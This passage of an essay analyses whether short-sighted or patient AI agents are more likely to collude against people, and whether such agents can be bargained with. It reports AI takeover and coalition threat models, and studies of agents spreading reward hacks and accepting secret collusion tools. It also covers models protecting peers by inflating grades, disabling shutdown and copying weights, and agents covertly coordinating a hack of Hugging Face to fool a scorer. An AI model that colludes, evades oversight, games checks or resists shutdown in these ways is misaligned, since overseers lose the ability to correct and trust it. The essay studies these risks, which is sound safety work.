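Yudkowsky's argument does not require the systems to want the same thing. Two systems might each want to control the world's resources for a different purpose. Each values winning control at 1, and losing or being shut down by people at 0. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, which is better than being shut down. The plan stops being attractive only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each values the other's victory at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same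 as being shut down. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could give two systems exactly opposite goals with current training methods.

This example assumes that the plot is certain to succeed. If it succeeds with probability p and twenty systems then draw lots, each has a p/20 chance of winning. A system that expects to gain more by continuing to work for people should stay out. This is one reason some researchers want people to be able to make deals with AI systems.

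AI systems planning to act together against people would also need some reason to trust each other. Yudkowsky argues that very capable systems could predict one another. Each would consider the range of systems that the other might be, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join on the same terms because they could not predict the systems nearly as well. If people could predict them that well, he adds, they would not need AI systems to check each other, because they could deal with one system that they understood.

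Drexler says he is claiming only that some arrangements of untrusted systems make collusion fail, so a single example of an arrangement in which they would collude does not refute him. A critic would have to show that nearly all arrangements fail to stop collusion, and he thinks nobody has done so. One researcher objected that developers have to choose which approaches to pursue, so it matters how likely an arrangement is to work. Drexler agreed.

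Yudkowsky accepts that people could probably keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asks what those systems could do to prevent a disaster once someone builds stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that good defenses are in place before the stronger ones arrive. Here they disagree less about collusion than about whether systems weak enough to be kept from cooperating would be useful.

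Drexler seems right that some safe arrangements exist. But developers can't tell from that alone whether a particular group of agents is safe, and they don't usually choose arrangements with collusion in mind.

### Copies, allies and pairs

Copies of one model are the most awkward case for Drexler. Two copies that receive the same question will give the same answer, even if it is misleading, without any incentive to coordinate. Copies that receive different questions might still back each other up. Drexler advises treating any number of copies as a single source of information and using different systems as proposers and critics. He adds that limits on communication can still stop copies from coordinating on anything that requires sharing new information.

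How often developers could follow this advice depends on how much the available systems differ. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, argued that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar. Training a system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains one will run many copies, and competitors are likely to imitate a method that worked. He concluded that the systems in use at any one time will probably be about equally aligned, or equally misaligned, with people's aims.

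If Hubinger is right, the calculation that gives each system a 5% chance of refusing no longer holds. A hundred systems that always decide alike have a 95% chance of all joining the plot, the same as one system. The evidence is mixed. Models from different companies still behave very differently, as in the donation game, where at δ = 0.1 one model never donated and another always did. But a company that runs a thousand agents at once will often use the same model for nearly all of them.

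Another reply to Yudkowsky is that some AI systems would side with people. Suppose one system wants to preserve humanity but remove pleasure, and another wants to preserve humanity but increase pleasure. Their natural compromise is to preserve humanity and leave pleasure alone, which is better for people than what either system wants. The ability to predict each other well, which worries Yudkowsky, might also help partly aligned systems find each other, because they could identify the systems whose goals are closest to their own.

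This argument holds only if some systems are partly aligned and their errors differ, but Hubinger expects the systems to share errors. Even if the friendlier coalition won, it might protect people without leaving them in charge. That would be a poor result by Drexler's standards too, since his proposal is meant to keep people in charge.

The number of systems matters for safety methods such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. One researcher who found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups agreed with Yudkowsky about debate. He thought that in an unconstrained game between two systems, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as they become more capable. Debate looks bad by Drexler's conditions because it involves only two systems, often copies of one model, and each sees everything the other says.

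Debate rewards the two systems for opposite results during training, but this doesn't guarantee that they will have opposite goals. As with the gold coins in Carlsmith's example, a system can earn the reward without adopting exactly what the reward measures as its goal. Larger groups don't guarantee competition either, since even five patient sellers kept prices above the competitive level.

### What would hold a coalition together?

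Threats of later punishment could hold a coalition together, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two monitoring systems might cover up each other's mistakes for months, each knowing that if it reported the other, the other would stop covering for it. Sufficiently short-sighted agents could not keep this up. A coalition that acted only once would need something else to hold it together.

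Agents that can predict each other need no such threat. Take the payoffs from the earlier dilemma: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. The agents meet once. Suppose the other agent predicts your choice correctly with probability p and then does whatever it has predicted you will do. If you cooperate, you get 3 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so you expect 3p. If you defect, you get 1 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong, so you expect p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Cooperating is at least as good when

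3p ≥ 4 − 3p, or p ≥ 2/3.

This condition does not include the discount factor, so an agent with δ = 0 would cooperate with a good enough predictor. Even short-sighted agents that act at different times might cooperate for the same reason. For exact copies in identical situations, p is 1, so each copy can treat its choice as one between a payoff of 3 for both and a payoff of 1 for both.

The calculation assumes that the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other agent has predicted. A player in a standard game theory textbook instead takes the other's move as fixed and therefore defects. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct, and nobody can be sure which a future AI system would use. A developer who relies on short horizons to prevent coalitions is therefore also making an uncertain assumption about how the agents reason about copies and predictors.

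An agent also needs a reason to want power. Goals about the distant future provide one, since control over resources helps with almost anything an agent might want to achieve over a century. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains much less from taking over a data center. This motive doesn't depend on whether threats, predictions or shared identity hold the group together.

Fairly modest discounting would greatly weaken an agent's motive for a slow bid for power. At δ = 0.9, a prize 100 steps away has to be nearly 38,000 times as valuable as what the agent gives up for it now. A cut in patience too small to stop price-fixing in Keppo and colleagues' market could therefore remove most of that motive. However, this argument assumes that the agent discounts everything. If training left it with even a weak preference for some distant outcome that it did not discount, a large enough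 prize would restore the motive.

Fear of coalitions is thus a reason to shorten AI systems' horizons if threats of later punishment hold the coalition together, or if its members want something in the distant future. If the members cooperate because they are copies or can predict one another well, and they want something they could get today, shortening their horizons changes nothing. Harm from such coalitions isn't part of q, the share of harm that patience makes possible. The members of the coalition Yudkowsky fears cooperate by predicting one another, but they want control of the future. Someone who shares his fear could still favor short horizons, but only because they would remove that motive.

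### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Agents can all misbehave in the same way without forming a coalition. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and only code that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

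When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a file that listed their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. The results below come from several of the experiments.

| What the file showed | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
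| A cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each and planted one cheater in every network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

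Nothing in these results suggests that the agents struck a bargain. They did not gain from each other's cheating, and they copied the cheat about as often with a message from the cheater recommending it (53 of 84 agents) as without one (54 of 84). One sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat while working alone, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. Vaid thinks the agents treated acceptance as permission, though the file also showed them a method that worked. Either way, the reward for cheating came at once, so a short-sighted agent would have had the same reason to copy.

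The results do undermine the assumption in Drexler's proposal that many systems provide many independent checks, because a single accepted cheat can make most of the checks fail together. But a warning from a single honest agent could also prevent much of the cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning only 2 did. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

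Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which company's models behave better may depend on the task. If differences this large persist, mixing models would provide some of the diversity that Drexler wants.

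### Secret alliances and loyalty to other models

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), agents had a clearer opportunity to collude. Four agents competed in a game, and one was offered a secret advantage that it could share with a partner of its choice. The advantage was either a private channel or private hints about strategy. The standard offer stated that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. Both the agent and its chosen partner could refuse.

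Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The wording of the offer mattered a great deal, as these acceptance rates for the private channel show:

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |
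| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two models that refused an openly unfair offer often accepted the same offer when it didn't mention the unfairness. So did four newer models, and real accomplices would have no reason to mention it. The high acceptance rates are less alarming than they look, however, because ten of the twelve models also accepted fair tools, open to all players, at least 95% of the time. The experiment may have partly measured a habit of accepting whatever the prompt offers.

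The instruction to maximize survival and points explains some of the rest. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always took the private channel. The eight openly available models accepted the hints as often as before.

Many of the accepted offers did not lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation. As a result, only 30% of GPT-4.1's offers of a private channel and 3% of its offers of hints ended in an alliance. This is a small example of how a mix of models can obstruct collusion, though a mix would protect less against agents that knew which partners to avoid.

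When small, openly available models did form alliances, the other players did worse. In one of the games, members of an alliance with a private channel went from scoring about 10 points per game to about 32. These alliances fit the definition of collusion, but the victims were other AI players and the goal was to win a game that people had set up. Zeng and Rudzicz did not vary how much the agents cared about later games, so the study gives no estimate of q.

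Protecting another model from its operators comes closer to the coalitions that worry Yudkowsky. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. In some, the model had to grade another AI agent whose work was bad enough that an honest grade would end its use. In others, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model learned from company files or a stored memory how well the two had worked together.

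All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. The rate varied by model and task, up to 99% in the most extreme case. Models did more to protect agents that had cooperated well with them, but they also protected some that had not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer.

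*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, suggests that this behavior may reflect a reluctance to harm any colleague, human or AI, rather than loyalty among AI systems. It repeated the main tests on five of the models and found the same general pattern, although some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models in this test, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI.

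The behavior also doesn't clearly increase with ability. Across five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the larger versions generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven.

One model protecting another is not a coalition, because the protected model does nothing and may not know about it. This protection can still do harm. If AI graders are lenient toward other AI systems, people will keep using systems they should have withdrawn, even if the systems never plan anything together. Favoring an agent with a good record looks a little like reciprocity in a repeated game, where a rescued partner might return the favor. But none of these tests varied whether the two models would meet again, so they can't show whether patience matters. If models protect others because they are generally reluctant to harm colleagues, a shorter horizon probably wouldn't stop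 them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest thing so far to a real coalition appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

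The agents were trying to get passing scores. Many had tasks that no one could complete by the permitted route, and they set out together to find a way to deceive the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board soon joined it, because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

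This fits the definition of a coalition, but the agents' aim was narrow. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that wanted to falsify records of their own actions aimed to fool the scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover whether they would have gone on to do something worse. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

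Most of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal research model. They could communicate, they dealt with each other repeatedly, and their projects did not need every agent to take part. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but the isolation failed. Drexler could say that the incident went as his list predicts. Yudkowsky's side could reply that even agents far from superintelligent got around the constraint people had set up.

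The incident also bears on patience. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn something. The agents that volunteered were often near the end of their budgets, so they would soon stop running and could expect no favors in return. In the standard theory, an agent in its last round has no reason to keep cooperating. One reluctant agent, under pressure from another, decided that fairness required it to keep its promise.

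Some of this has ordinary explanations. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Others put their own task first. For example, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments called off its own attempt because of the risk. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some settings, and that habit may have carried over. But fear of later punishment explains very little of what the volunteers did.

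Limiting the agents' preferences to the current task would probably not have prevented the attack, because they were trying to get a passing score on that task. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to respond by training models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels. This addresses how the agents influenced each other but doesn't change how far ahead they look.

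## Would a patient AI be easier or harder for people to deal with?

People may want long-term bargains with AI systems. A developer might want an AI to report its own faults, or to work honestly when nobody can check, in return for something later. The value of these bargains belongs in B, the useful cooperation that needs patience, but people can easily overlook it when debating whether agents will collude with one another. If a powerful AI would stay peaceful because of these bargains, B could be very large.

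### Trade in place of conflict

A law professor and a philosopher have worked out the case for patience in most detail, although they rarely mention patience itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people want) as two players. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking full control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. In this table, the AI's payoff comes first:

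| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so each side tries to disable the other for good, which means they play the game only once.

Threats of punishment don't help here, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be deleted would be fragile. People would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and keep more than 3,000 for the arrangement to be worthwhile to them. They can do both if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

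Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. But mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so peace still depends on each side expecting the other not to attack.

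The model leaves out discounting, and a footnote suggests that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, future trades are worth at most 3,000, however many there are.

This is less demanding than it sounds if trade is frequent. A δ of about 0.8 per year is enough with one trade a day, and about 0.55 is enough with 1,000 trades a year. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, so even a fairly impatient AI might have too much to lose. But an AI that cared only about the present step would compare a gain of 3 with one of 5,000.

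The trade also needs to have no known end. Salib and Goldstein say so, but in their appendix peace seems to hold in a game of only three rounds. Each round of trade there is worth 4, and attacking sets the attacker's total at 10, erasing whatever it earned before. Three rounds of trade are worth 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking. If the attacker could keep its earlier gains, it would do better to trade twice and then attack, for a total of 18.

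Rights would also make deterrence possible. An AI that owns property can be fined, and one that runs a profitable business can lose permission to do so. Both penalties come after the offense, so they deter only an AI that cares about what happens later.

### Paying later for help now

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a narrower proposal that doesn't require new rights for every AI. It considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI expects a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may well have different goals. Because its prospects without a deal are poor, the AI might accept payment for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or no longer sabotaging safety research.

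The payment would be a donation to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* likewise recommends paying after the transition to far more advanced AI, when checking should take very little effort. Waiting also gives the AI a reason to keep its promise, because it gets paid only if people are still in charge.

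Redwood Research acknowledges that delayed payment in these deals won't work if the AI discounts the future heavily. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 per year, a payment of 100 in ten years is worth about 60 to the AI today. With a δ of 0.1, it is worth 0.00000001, and no realistic increase in the payment would make up for that.

There is little evidence so far about what deals AIs would accept. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object openly to tasks. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to bring its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If being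 heard matters most to a model, people can offer that immediately, and the model's patience is less important.

### A patient AI can also wait

In Salib and Goldstein's model, patience favors peace because an attack pays immediately and trade pays slowly. A real takeover might take years to pay off. Suppose trade brings the AI 3 a year, while a revolt would end the trade at once, take five years, and then bring in 10 a year forever. The AI does better by revolting if

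10δ⁵ > 3, or δ > 0.79.

In this example, the patient AI revolts and the impatient one keeps trading. If the revolt had only a 50% chance of success and failure left the AI with nothing, the threshold would rise to 0.90, but the more patient AI would still be the more dangerous one. Whether patience makes an AI safer therefore depends partly on whether the gains from betrayal come before or after the gains from cooperation.

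A patient AI could also trade peacefully while it grew stronger, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make this possible by letting an AI build up wealth, but they reply that without rights, an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack early anyway. They would also forbid AIs from investing in weapons or from improving themselves without human oversight, and they suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also argues for AI property rights, adds that AIs would remain loyal to such an arrangement partly because it protected them from each other. This reason would be weaker for an AI that was already stronger than its rivals, or allied with them.

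Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to offer long after AIs surpass them at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500 to her, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Once the AI gains nothing from trade, being more patient gives it no reason to keep trading.

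An AI that cares about the future also has a reason to resist replacement, since it could no longer pursue its goals once replaced. People could weaken this motive by agreeing that a foundation would keep serving those goals afterwards. Legal rights might make it harder for people to switch an AI off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that they need not, because courts already balance conflicting rights and could allow a shutdown after a fair procedure. However, an AI that people can still shut down has less reason to count on a payment that arrives years later.

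Deals can also create bad incentives. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI might then scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. This plan, too, is more attractive to an AI that looks ahead.

### An offer of payment next year

Suppose developers offer an AI a payment worth 100 next year if it discloses a fault in itself today. In the simplest case, the AI immediately loses 20 by disclosing the fault, perhaps because the developers stop giving it work it values. In another case, the fault gives the AI a 20% chance of a prize worth 1,000 in five years, and disclosure would end that chance. The table compares a patient AI (δ = 0.95 per year) with a short-sighted one (δ = 0.1 per year).

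| Situation | Patient AI: payment against loss | Short-sighted AI: payment against loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs 20 today, AI fully trusts the offer | 95 against 20: discloses | 10 against 20: refuses |
| Costs 20 today, AI thinks payment is 50% likely | 47.5 against 20: discloses | 5 against 20: refuses |
| Costs 20 today, developers pay today | 100 against 20: discloses | 100 against 20: discloses |
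| Costs a 20% chance of the later prize, AI fully trusts the offer | 95 against 155: refuses | 10 against 0.002: discloses |

The first two rows support the case for patience. The short-sighted AI would accept an offer of at least 200 if it fully trusted the developers to pay, or at least 400 if it thought payment was 50% likely. The patient AI would accept about 21 in the first case and 42 in the second.

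In the last row, the patient AI refuses because the fault is worth more to it than the payment. The short-sighted AI gives up the fault for very little because it hardly values the prize. If the chance of winning the prize were 1%, roughly the limit in Redwood Research's proposal, the patient AI would value the fault at about 8 and accept the payment. It would start to refuse if the chance were about 12%.

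Suppose the developers pay the AI in advance for a year of honest security work. Once it has the money, a short-sighted AI has no reason to do the work and may neglect it whenever that is easier. But it also has almost no reason to plant a weakness it could exploit in five years. A patient AI has more reason to do the work, because that protects its reputation and future pay, but it also has more reason to plant the weakness.

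People could get around a short-sighted AI's unreliability by buying only what they can check immediately. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering such deals. Evidence of misalignment suits them well because one instance of a model can provide it in one conversation. A promise not to seize power is much harder to buy, since nearly every instance would have to keep it for a long time, and people might have no way to check whether they had.

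### Power, trust and price

Patience is most useful in an AI of intermediate power. Salib and Goldstein expect people to control weak systems without bargaining, and they think the strongest systems could ignore both trade and threats. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar limit, using a model in which people choose whether to trust an AI or act first to stop it. Conflict is the only equilibrium in the model once the AI expects at least as much from fighting as from peace. If AI abilities improve quickly, the period in which deals are useful could be short. An AI that honestly accepted a bargain while it was weak might also no longer want to keep it once it was stronger. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which favors cooperation, accepts that people could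 not enforce an equilibrium with AIs that had surpassed them.

The AI must also believe that people will keep their promises. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers an offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people will honor it, and the AI halves the value again because it can't fully trust its evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of all future resources. That might dissuade an AI with a 10% chance of taking over from trying, but probably not one with a 20% chance.

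An AI could reasonably doubt a promise of later payment, since researchers often deceive models in safety tests and a company could take back money that the AI had no legal right to own. Some researchers therefore want companies to mark genuine offers in a way that they never use for tests. If people can't make believable promises, they have to pay at once, so an AI's patience becomes much less useful in bargaining, though its dangers remain.

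Patience is also less dangerous when people can satisfy the AI's goals with a small share of resources. An AI that wanted only a millionth of the universe's resources would have little reason to risk a fight for the rest. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals extremely strong because satisfying such AIs would take so little. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* argues for deals less strongly, because some people would probably give a helpful AI that much even without a promise. An AI that always wants more is harder to satisfy, but it might still accept a modest share if its chance of winning everything were small enough.

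Short-sighted AIs are easy to satisfy if they want something that people can deliver immediately, such as a high score or more computing time. But some might care only about what happens within a short stretch of text. People would have almost no way to reward those AIs and would have to rely on monitoring and control, though AIs with such short-term concerns would also be unlikely to attempt a takeover.

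## Does training for a short horizon produce a short-sighted agent?

The calculations so far have treated an agent's patience as a number that developers can set. They can set it for a Q-learning program, but a language model has no such setting. Developers can only choose which rewards to credit to each action in training, and hope that the trained model values outcomes over the same period. How often this works largely determines s, the share of agents that stay short-sighted.

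*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 online essay, distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking but says it is unclear exactly what myopic thinking is. This is partly because an agent can care only about the present and still act as if it were patient.

### Why a short-sighted agent might leave the button alone

The essay illustrates this with a game. In each episode (a stretch of activity that training rewards as a unit), an agent can press a button. Pressing it adds 1 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 10 in the next episode. An agent with a δ above 0.1 is patient enough to leave the button alone, but one with a δ of 0 should press it every time.

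Safety researchers would prefer an agent that presses the button. An agent that doesn't press gives up something now for a larger gain later, and so does an AI that hides its aims during training so that it can act on them later. An agent that reliably presses would not make that trade.

Now suppose a short-sighted agent believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned just as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 and loses 10. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Let p be the probability that the two make the same choice. Pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10(1 − p), so refraining is at least as good when

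−10(1 − p) ≥ 1 − 10p, or p ≥ 0.55.

The agent doesn't care about its successor. It treats its own choice as evidence of what the other agent did, as copies of an agent do when they cooperate in a single meeting.

An agent's uncertainty about its own position can have the same effect. Suppose pressing instead takes 10 from every episode after the thousandth. An agent that knows it is in episode 5 should press. But if it sees more than a 10% chance that it is already past episode 1,000, it should not press, because its own expected loss is then greater than 1. The essay applies the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but there is a 50% chance that the game swaps the two players' moves. An agent that cooperates then expects 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while one that defects expects 2 and 1, so even a purely short-sighted agent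 should cooperate. A language model that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use faces similar uncertainty.

A developer also learns little about what an agent wants from knowing that it is short-sighted. For any series of actions, there is a short-sighted goal that would produce it. For example, the agent could want, right now, not to press the button. According to the essay, such goals are unlikely in practice because they seem more complicated than the ones training would find first.

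One possible remedy is to build an agent that can't reason in these ways, so that it always defects against copies of itself and never doubts where it is. A commenter on the essay thought this would be about as hard as giving an agent good aims. The agent might also change how it reasons, because agents that cooperate with their copies do better.

### Learners that cooperated with their future selves

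An early experiment showed that the training process itself can produce patient behavior in learners that should have none. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depended on what it did now and what it had done in the round before:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
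| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0 | ½ |
| **Defected last round** | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always brings ½ more now but lowers the next reward by 1, so cooperating earns more total discounted reward for any agent with a discount factor δ above ½. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set δ (their γ) to 0, so they wanted the agent to defect.

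Plain learners almost always defected. Each had a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting, and training changed this number based only on the current round's reward.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the speed of learning. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but learners in large populations often came to cooperate with their future selves. Larger populations and shorter intervals both made this more common.

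Krueger and colleagues proposed two causes and tested each separately. One is that selection can cover a longer span than the training inside it. A learner that has been cooperating is already receiving the benefits when population-based training compares it with a defector, so the cooperator is copied. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of training that maximized total reward over the last few rounds. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the total covered more than one round.

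The other cause is that an agent's successive actions tend to match, which can matter even without selection. The researchers ran a form of Q-learning with γ = 0 that usually chose the action with the higher estimated reward but experimented 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

This can happen because each action's reward in the table depends on the program's previous move. If the program were equally likely to have cooperated or defected last time, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so it would learn to defect. But a program that mostly repeats itself defects mainly after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0. This can keep its estimates of what the two actions earn close together, so it never settles on defecting. Some of the short-sighted pricing programs that Asker and colleagues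 studied had a similar problem.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, but cooperation still reached 20% in one combination of a small population and a short interval.

Rotation did not work in a more realistic simulation of a program that recommends news. The program had to predict what users would click, but it could also improve its score by changing users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict. Population-based training made both the interests and the mix of users shift faster, even with rotation. The extra shift appeared only in programs that were right more than about 60% of the time, so a weak system might pass a test of short-sightedness that a stronger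 one would fail.

These learners were far too simple to show how often a language model would behave this way. But developers of language models also select over long periods, keeping the versions that finish long tasks or please customers for months. That selection could favor patience even if every training step rewarded only short-term results.

### How MONA supplies foresight from outside

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more recent attempt at short-sighted training with a method called MONA. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps, none sufficient alone, to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A secret bargain with a delayed benefit has much the same structure.

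Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that each action maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and the other terms are rewards for later steps. Training can therefore reinforce a step that earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward possible. Purely short-sighted training keeps only r₁. Since this would often make the agent poor at long tasks, MONA adds an approval reward, A₁, and maximizes

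r₁ + A₁.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. It has to judge the step without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, the agent does as well as the best possible long-horizon agent.

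In the main theorem, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state of the world that affects them. With MONA, only r₁ and A₁ count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the immediate result of its action. It can still gain by influencing the overseer, for example by making a step look more useful than it is.

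### Easy tests, coded messages and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, so very easy tests could score as well as demanding ones. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many tests it passed.

Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.1, and the code passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.1 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 either way.

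The results from ten runs of each method fit this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and earned higher rewards, but its code did worse than the MONA model's on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited the test-writing step with the code's later success.

MONA gave the model no incentive to start writing easy tests, but in this example it gave no incentive to stop either, so a model that already had the habit might have kept it. A model that learned patience before its short-sighted training might likewise stay patient.

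Another experiment comes closer to collusion because it involved a hidden message. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

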